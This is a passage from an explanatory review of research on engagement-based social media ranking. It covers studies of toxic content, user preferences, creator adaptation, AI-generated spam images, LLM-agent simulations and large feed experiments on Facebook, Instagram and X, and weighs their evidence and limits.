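The feed ranked by users' stated preferences contained more happiness than the engagement-based feed, and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political sides. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also had fewer partisan tweets, mainly because it had fewer from the reader's political opponents.

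Even when asked to reflect, many participants wanted to see their opponents insulted, which complicates the idea that algorithms force hostility on people who dislike it. Ranking posts by participants' answers could therefore reinforce an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The engagement-based feed, by contrast, showed people more from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, against 11%).

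A pool of twenty tweets is a poor test for an echo chamber, though, because an engagement ranking had picked half of them and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

If hostile posts keep people on a site, removing them should reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this without the platforms' cooperation in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that "can improve" their experience of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks, then hid toxic text from about half of them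 for six weeks.

The extension hid any post or comment that a classifier scored above 0.3 for toxicity, which means roughly three in ten people would call it toxic. Hiding an item usually took less than half a second, and the content below moved up to fill the gap. The extension removed 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

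Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. The estimate for Twitter was also negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Facebook users saw 27% fewer advertisements and opened 24% fewer comment sections. Twitter users opened 13% fewer comment sections. The number of likes and posts changed little, so people apparently read arguments that they would not publicly endorse. Users' own posts were also 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

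These effects are modest and less statistically certain than they first appear. The overall index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. With standard errors that account for the correlation in each person's behaviour from one day to the next, that fall is significant only at the 10% level, although the result for Facebook alone is still significant at 5%. The extension also worked only on computers, and participants did around 40% of their Facebook and Twitter browsing elsewhere.

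To find out whether users benefited, the researchers asked participants at the end about their well-being and about how much money they would want, or pay, to keep the extension for another month. Neither measure differed detectably between the groups, but only about half the participants answered, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

### A user with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that tries to please its users but can observe only how much they consume. The platform is like a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, assumes the guest enjoyed them, and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl.

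The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self takes the next one with probability $p$, without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$, and once it has had enough, further items have no value to it. An item it wants has average value $\bar{v}$, and every item uses time the person could have spent on something else, which would have had value $W$.

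A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net benefit of $\bar{v}-W$. The second is an overrun of $p/(1-p)$ items, during which the reflective self would like to leave and loses $W$ each time. Adding the parts gives

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

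Suppose an item the user wants is worth 1.5 and the time it takes is worth 1. The reflective self wants ten items on average, and nothing hooks the impulsive self. Engineers then try some changes:

| Feed | Items wanted | $p$ | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

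The second and third feeds both lengthen the session by 40%. An A/B test that measures session length would score them equally, although one helps the user and the other takes away most of the benefit. If the engineers can only adjust $p$, the longest session they can reach is 15 items, where the benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the benefit is always zero at the longest session when only $p$ can be adjusted. Beyond that point, the user quits abruptly, and the only warning in the company's data would have been rising engagement.

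Making a feed harder to put down can also benefit the user. Suppose the items that hook people are also somewhat more enjoyable, so $\bar{v}$ rises by 0.4 times $p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6 and the session grows from 10 items to 11. A company that stopped there would have served the user well, but if it continued to maximise session length, the session would reach between 18 and 19 items and the user's benefit would again be zero.

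The model assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the one that counts, which is as much a moral choice as a psychological one. It also assumes that users predict how their sessions will go, and so never keep visiting an app that makes them worse off on average, though real users may be worse at predicting this.

The model also doesn't assume a greedy company. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) instead derive a similar divergence from the platform's business model. A platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful posts if they increase the time people spend there. If it charges for subscriptions instead, and there are no network effects, that incentive disappears because harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

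The toxic-content study included a second experiment, with about 4,000 Americans, which gives direct evidence that people can click more on posts that benefit them less. Each participant typed out two posts as practice for a paid job of transcribing 100 more. For some, the second post declared hatred of Black people. Others got the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the racial group. The hateful version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, which earned them nothing. They also asked for 62 cents more to do the job, on an average of about $13.60, when they should have accepted less if they had enjoyed the post more. They rated the practice posts as less entertaining, too.

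The extra 62 cents loses statistical significance when the pilot participants are excluded. A parallel test with a profane insult found no difference in the price, and people rated the profane version more entertaining than the polite one. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the abstract's claim that toxic posts arouse curiosity but removed its mention of welfare. The experiment still undermines the inference from more clicks to more benefit, because clicks rose and the price didn't fall.

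### Does ranking only mirror demand?

A defender of engagement ranking can accept most of these results and still object that the feed only reflects what people want. Users follow the hostile accounts, open the comment sections and come back the next day. Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, because people can say they want something without having to act on it. Milli and colleagues note that the worry about YouTube's recommendations leading viewers to extremism weakened when later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

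Some of the evidence supports this. In the hiding experiment, users for whom the extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on websites it didn't filter, mostly social media such as Reddit. That equals most of the estimated time lost on the three filtered platforms, which totals 2.3 minutes. Users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand also cut their engagement the most.

In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some users. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%, which suggests that they valued something in the personalised feed. If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts seen rather than their share of the feed, lower use alone could explain the fall. Users with random feeds also shared a larger proportion of the toxic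 posts they saw, which is hard to attribute to the algorithm because it was no longer choosing their posts.

So some users do want hostile posts. But the objection holds only if the ranked feed matches what users want and those wants don't depend on the ranking.

The first condition fails for political tweets in the Twitter audit. It also fails in a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed. Users' values matched these posts fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For the values that the For You feed promoted from among the same posts, the correlation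 was −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour posts that matched users' values less.

This mismatch was mainly among Democrats, at −0.23. For Republicans it was −0.04, and slightly positive in a replication. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and X's earlier code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. If so, the feed reflects users' behaviour but gives most weight to the kind they use to object. The explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, and only 6.8% of them, or about 65, were replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

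On the second condition, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested whether the ranking changes what people choose. They showed each participant ten articles about one news event, from outlets across the American political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it.

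In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to attract a click for each place it moved up, so it was about twice as likely to be clicked at the top as at the bottom. People favoured articles that matched their own views. Those at the political extremes would like or share about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

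In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw lists that changed with earlier participants' choices. One set counted only clicks and was the same for everybody. The other had separate rankings for left, centre and right, and a like or share added 100 points to the one point for a click. Under that rule, a click by someone on the far left added 51 points on average, compared with 31 to 41 for a click by a moderate or centrist, so the most committed users had more influence over what everyone on their side saw.

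Participants got one kind of list or the other at random, so tastes should have been much the same in both groups. Yet under the second rule, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15 to 20% less often. Centrists' clicks didn't change noticeably. If demand means what people click on, the ranking changed the demand it was supposed to reflect.

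The experiment's conditions were extreme. Even Facebook's 2018 formula gave a significant comment only 30 times the points of a like, and participants in the experiment had to choose an article, so they couldn't show disapproval by leaving. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together. When the researchers varied them separately in simulations, personalisation had the larger effect. There were three lists for each combination of topic and rule, so chance differences between lists could have affected the results, although the main pattern held when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks together.

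The defender is therefore right that removing hostile posts would deny people some things they really want, including some that they endorse wanting on reflection. But a feed's designers have to decide which kinds of behaviour to count, and from which users, and the results depend on those decisions.

### Where surveys can mislead

Much of the evidence against the view that engagement ranking reflects what users want comes from what people told researchers, and those answers may be unreliable. Participants may not want to admit that they enjoy a fight. This can't fully explain the results of the Twitter audit, because its participants readily asked for tweets that attacked the other side. The audit's question was also vague. Milli and colleagues asked whether users wanted "tweets like" the one in front of them, and a person could say no because of its tone, its subject or its author.

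Rating twenty tweets in a row is also tiring, and it makes people consider posts they would normally scroll past. The researchers dropped anyone who failed their attention checks, but a survey still measures, almost by design, what people prefer on reflection. It can show that these preferences differ from what people engage with, but not which of the two a feed should follow.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general (56% were Democrats, against 43% in a national survey). Epstein and colleagues later found a worse mismatch for Democrats on X, so the audit may overstate how much the average user disliked the political tweets. Elon Musk had owned Twitter for only a few months when the audit ran, and the company has since rebuilt much of its ranking.

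People may also be wrong about what is good for them, even when they reflect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) again filtered toxic posts, and this time found that users' mental health got worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people above a screening threshold for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that users felt lonelier, and that seeing fewer badly behaved people made them think less well of their own morals by comparison. Both explanations are tentative, and the earlier hiding experiment found no detectable change in well-being. But if the result holds up, a feed could give people what they say they want and still leave some of them worse off.

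## How creators and publishers adapt to the score

The Twitter audit compared two selections of existing tweets, and the hiding experiments removed posts that people had already written. But people also change what they post when they see what does well in a feed. They repeat what worked, copy rivals who do better, and may give up if they never find an audience. BuzzFeed and several political parties told Facebook they were adapting in this way.

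Adaptation can speed up selection among posts. In the first section's invented feed, the hostile share rose from 10% to 14.3% in one round. Suppose creators also notice what does well and turn one in twenty of the remaining posts hostile. The share then reaches 18.6% in the same round. Their switch makes the transmission term in the Price equation positive, whereas imperfect copying made it negative.

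### A game of quality and tricks

A creator can raise engagement by making something better or by giving it a more sensational headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this choice as a game. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality $q$ and how many tricks $s$ to put into it. In the simplest version,

$$\text{engagement} = q + s, \qquad \text{benefit to user} = q - \frac{s}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{cost to creator} = q + \gamma s$$

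Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, $\alpha$ is what a post is worth to the user if its creator makes no effort, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform discards any post that would leave the user worse off than reading nothing, then shows the remaining post with the highest engagement. Its creator earns 1, and the others earn nothing even though they have already paid their costs.

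With two creators, $t = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and tricks that take no effort ($\gamma = 0$), each creator adds tricks until the user is only just willing to read, which happens at $s = q + 1$. The creator with the higher quality then wins, because the user also tolerates more tricks when quality is higher.

A rival can beat any fixed level of quality by going slightly higher, until the effort required is worth as much as the prize. In equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing strategy alone, both therefore pick their quality at random between 0 and 1. For example, a creator who picks 0.6 wins 60% of the time and puts in effort worth 0.6 of the prize, so that choice breaks even on average, as does every other.

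The higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3. The table compares this outcome with what the same creators would do if the platform ranked by quality alone or showed a random post.

| Ranking rule | Quality of the post shown | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking leads creators to produce as much quality as quality ranking does, but their tricks cancel all of its value to the user. The user is better off with the random rule than with engagement ranking, even though the random rule gives creators no reason to make any effort.

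Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection serves users better than engagement ranking whenever all users are alike and $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. The result therefore depends on posts made without effort being worth reading, which is plausible for a friend's holiday photos but much less so for investigative journalism.

Quality can fall when tricks take more effort. If they take half as much effort as quality ($\gamma = 0.5$) and everything else stays the same, the average quality of the post shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators divert some effort from quality to tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't necessarily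 benefit the user. In this example, the user's benefit rises slightly when tricks take more effort, from 0 to 0.08, because some of the winning posts contain fewer tricks than the user would put up with. Publishing the formula would remove that small gain.

When users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking can work well or badly. If there are many distinct groups, a creator can realistically aim at only one of them, so the potential audience is small and the creator has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct such a case, in which engagement ranking produces less engagement than quality ranking would, even though it always picks the most engaging post available. This can't happen if users are all alike. The researchers also find cases, with two groups of fairly similar tolerance, in which engagement ranking serves users better than random selection.

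The model also predicts that higher-quality posts will contain more tricks, since users accept more tricks from a post that offers them more. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on survey data from the Twitter audit's researchers, using the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of favourites as a measure of quality. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is thin support for the prediction, and the same correlation would appear if people favourited tweets for their anger, regardless of quality.

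The model assumes that users never read a post that leaves them worse off. Real users sometimes do, so they could fare worse than the table suggests. The quality ranking also assumes that the platform knows each post's quality, which a real platform can't observe directly and would have to estimate, for instance by asking some of its users.

### Learning outrage from likes

Few people who post work out an equilibrium, but they can all see how many likes they get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether people express more outrage after others reward them for it. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier to recognise it using 26,000 tweets, then applied the classifier to 12.7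 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, a less political group, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

When someone's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. The result also held when the researchers accounted for events on particular days, such as a two-day scandal that could raise both the likes on the first day and the outrage on the second.

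This effect is small. If each doubling of feedback had the same effect, ten times the usual feedback would add only 7 to 10%. Brady and colleagues reply that small effects can accumulate over time and across a network, and that a political leader's tweets may get far more than double the usual response. But they also found that feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be wrong to compound 3% a day. They suggest that these users had already adjusted their behaviour. If so, the study measured only the end of the process and understates the total effect.

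Tweet histories alone can't establish cause, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 240 participants in total. In the experiments too, positive feedback for outrage made people more likely to express it again.

People also learned from what others around them posted. Users expressed more outrage in networks where it was common, even after accounting for their own views, and they responded less to likes in the most ideologically extreme networks. Hiding like counts might therefore have the least effect where outrage is most common.

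Evidence from other platforms is less consistent. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. When a hateful post got more upvotes, its author's next post was less likely to contain hate, but that person's posts over the following week were more likely to. This may be because people often write their next post before seeing most of the upvotes on the last one.

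Markowitz and Taylor also describe a study of Gab, a similar network, which found no link between the likes on 1,000 hateful or toxic posts and how toxic the same users were in their next post or over the next three months. By contrast, a study of more than 1.2 million tweets by US politicians found that uncivil tweets got more likes and that the politicians then became less civil. Social reward seems to encourage outrage and incivility on Twitter, but the evidence is mixed for hate speech on fringe networks.

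None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking, because likes depend both on how people react to a post and on how many people the ranked feed shows it to. An author whose angry post gets 500 likes instead of 50 can't tell whether readers liked it more or the program showed it to ten times as many of them, but either way the author learns that angry posts get more likes.

### AI-generated images on Facebook

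Spammers can adapt faster than newspapers or political parties because they don't care what they post. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers in April 2024. One image of a kitchen, from a page that used to be about cooking, got 40 million views and was among the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

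A page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a batch of watermelon carvings, then wood carvings, then plates of sushi. Captions spread from page to page and often included an appeal for a response. Posts captioned "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" drew more than a million interactions in about three months.

One Facebook page posted an image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" It got 209,000 reactions. The caption makes no sense for a crab, though it might for a wood carving, so whoever posted it had probably copied a phrase that worked elsewhere. This looks like selection by trial and error. The page owners wanted reach, but it is unlikely that they or anyone at Facebook set out to find a demand for images of Jesus as a crab.

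Facebook's feed helped AI-generated images reach people who didn't follow the pages that posted them. Posts from sources that users had no connection to rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. After DiResta and Goldstein clicked on some of these images for their research, Facebook began to show them more such images, from pages they didn't follow and on unrelated themes. They suspect that the ranking program promoted the images because it predicted they would get engagement. That fits what they saw, but they had no access to the program's scores.

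Many of the pages used attention on Facebook to make money elsewhere. Spam pages put a link in the first comment, which led to websites full of advertisements, while scam pages offered products that didn't exist or asked for personal details. Some older pages switched from mostly posting links to their own sites to posting eye-catching images, perhaps because their owners thought the feed favoured such images. If a platform paid creators directly for engagement, a page could earn money without persuading anyone to leave. Image generators had already made tricks, in the creator game's sense, almost effortless.

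The feed accounts for only part of the pages' success. Fifty of them had changed their names, and criminals had stolen some from their owners. A touring band's page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" in December 2023 and gained some 300,000 followers within about a week, which suggests fake accounts. The sample also exaggerates the amount of copying, because DiResta and Goldstein found some of the pages by searching for repeated captions. They didn't interview the people who ran the pages, so the motives are partly guesswork. Meta, which owns Facebook, told the researchers in April 2024 that it had acted against inauthentic behaviour on the pages and demoted the clickbait sites.

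### A simulated network and the case against the algorithm

Would people reward the same things if no program ranked their posts? In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network of 500 simulated users, each played by a language model (mostly GPT-4o-mini). The users' profiles came from a survey of American voters and included age, religion, party and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

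Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation was practically zero.

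Larooij and Törnberg write that all this happened without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. But in their main version, half of each user's timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had already attracted many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. A variant that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is the better test.

In that variant, attention was much less concentrated. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But users sorted themselves by party as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

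They trace the remaining problems to reposting. People repost what provokes them, and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, so the network grows around whatever provokes people. If this is right, much of the partisan sorting could remain even if a company switched off its ranking program.

Ranking can still worsen a problem that arises without it, as happened with anger in political tweets in the Twitter audit. The simulation measured who gained followers and reposts, not whether users changed what they wrote to gain them, so it provides little evidence about the adaptation that BuzzFeed and the parties described.

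A more basic doubt is that the partisan sorting may come from the language model rather than the design of the network. A model told to play a Republican churchgoer draws on what it has learned about such people, possibly including stereotypes. Sorting hardly changed when Larooij and Törnberg hid users' biographies from anyone deciding whom to follow, but posts can also reveal a user's politics. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns, but they may share the same biases. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point and warn that such simulations are hard to check against real data.

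Simulations of users can be partly checked against studies of people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, simulated 13,835 users reading real posts from X and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. One of these, adding news posts to the feed, had also been tested in a comparable study with human participants. The simulated and human results mostly pointed in the same direction, and the effects were similar in size after adjusting for how much news each group saw.

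This is encouraging only for short-run reactions to a changed feed, since the simulation lasted 20 steps. Larooij and Törnberg's network grew for 10,000 steps, and each follow affected what users saw next, so a slight bias in the language model's choices had far more time to build up.

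## What experiments on real feeds show about users' attitudes

Researchers have to experiment on real users to find out whether a ranked feed changes what people think, because simulations can't settle the question. They change the feeds of randomly chosen users and later survey them alongside users whose feeds stayed the same. Researchers ran four large experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2025. People's feelings about the opposing party changed in two of them but not in the other two.

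All four measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Respondents usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to figures that Cunningham (2023) collected for a critique of the first experiment, the American gap grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020. That is 0.6 degrees a year, or 1.1 standard deviations in all. It gives a rough way to compare the results, since 0.03 standard deviations comes to about 0.7 degrees. (The conversion uses the spread of answers in 1978. If the spread has grown since, 0.03 is worth more.)

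### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Meta ran the first experiment with outside academics during the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team and chose its 15 other members. Meta said it had no power to suppress unwelcome findings, but it was closely involved in the research questions and design.

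*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compares consenting Facebook and Instagram users who saw the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with others who kept the ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed did not detectably change their affective polarization, positions on issues or political knowledge.

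The experiment could have missed a change in affective polarization equal to about a year of the national trend, because its margin of error was about 0.03 standard deviations either way. Cunningham complains that the papers' abstracts and most of the public discussion reported no effect without giving the size of effect the data could rule out. He also points out that participants answered the relevant questions after about six weeks on average, rather than after the full three months.

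Two companion experiments gave similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of the 23,000 users in the study (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and their news knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations. Their polarization didn't detectably change, even though Facebook's own staff had blamed reshares for much of the hostility on the site. In the other, researchers demoted posts from politically like-minded sources and again found no detectable effect on polarization.

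Switching users to a chronological feed also doesn't isolate the effect of hostile posts on polarization. The chronological feed showed users less uncivil language but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

### Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, they were meant to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily. The experiment used the ranked feed as its comparison condition, so Meta was changing the baseline while the academics were using it. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, criticizes the original papers because none of them explicitly mentioned the changes.

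In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect of temporary changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 US election. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook dropped by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so ranking seems to protect users from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

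They probably don't account for all of it. Suppose the changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or 78% of the chronological feed's, so it would still have been 22% lower. The drop began in early November, more than a month into the experiment, so the correction should be smaller than that. (The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, which makes this a rough calculation.)

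The consequences for the result on attitudes are harder to work out. The average participant answered the survey in early November, within days of the drop, so the emergency changes had little time to affect most answers. But nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes began. Cunningham also notes that Facebook had already cut back partisan content before the experiment, so users with the ranked feed were probably seeing a milder version than they would have a few years earlier. According to some employees, the company later withdrew the emergency changes for the sake of growth.

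The same objection applies to a newer result from the project. In July 2026 researchers reported that they had removed posts from repeatedly fact-checked sources for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, again for three months around the election. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes changed on either platform. In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls this good science but notes that the researchers removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice.

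Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that even a flawless experiment in 2020 would have tested a feed that no longer exists, because Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 in response to TikTok. Reanalysing the 2020 data can't fix this problem.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's ranking in place and moved only the posts they suspected of polarizing people. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some politics there. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic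 practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days, and then the extension rearranged posts for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts so far down that exposure to them fell by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%.

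People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates only just reach statistical significance (the confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06). But the effects were in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys placed in the feed produced similar results. Three quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so it is unlikely that participants were adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

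Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the national trend. That is a fair guide to their size, but the national change built up over years and lasted, whereas the researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, which is too soon to show whether the shifts would last. The changes in emotion were short-lived. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference was no longer detectable by the final survey.

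According to the abstract, the interventions didn't significantly affect repost or like rates, but the data are too noisy to give much reassurance to a platform that wants to demote hostile posts. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group with fewer hostile posts, against 0.74% in its control group, and 1.07% in the group with more, against 0.52% in its control group. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are large enough that a company that tracks reposts would care about them if they were real.

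This experiment shows that hostile posts in a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show how much engagement ranking affects those feelings, because the researchers moved far more hostile posts than a switch to a chronological feed would.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and then paid them to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had started on the ranked feed. Some participants therefore switched ranking on and others switched it off, and each group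 could be compared with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. Guess and colleagues had tested only the effect of switching ranking off.

Turning ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations overall, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Participants gave more priority to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation, were more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and became more favourable to the Kremlin's side in the war in Ukraine. Turning ranking off changed none of these views. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarization.

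The percentages behind some of these results show a pattern that the averages hide.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
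| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The three groups that had used the ranked feed, whether for seven weeks or for years, gave similar answers to political questions. Only the group that had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. When someone on a chronological feed switches ranking on, she also sees posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and on X in 2023 the ranked feed contained more posts by political activists. She starts following some of these accounts, so their posts remain if she later returns to the chronological feed. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off removes little of what she finds persuasive.

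People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off didn't unfollow anyone in noticeable numbers. The researchers also collected the posts that participants would have seen in chronological order. These feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had stayed chronological. Solomon Messing had raised a related worry in a letter to *Science*, that recommendations of friends, pages and groups on Meta's platforms may polarize the network of people and sources a user is connected to.

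But only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% is about ten people. The new follows also seem too few to explain the whole change in opinion, since the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by twice as many percentage points. And the researchers didn't randomly assign people to follow activists, so the experiment can't show that following them changed people's minds.

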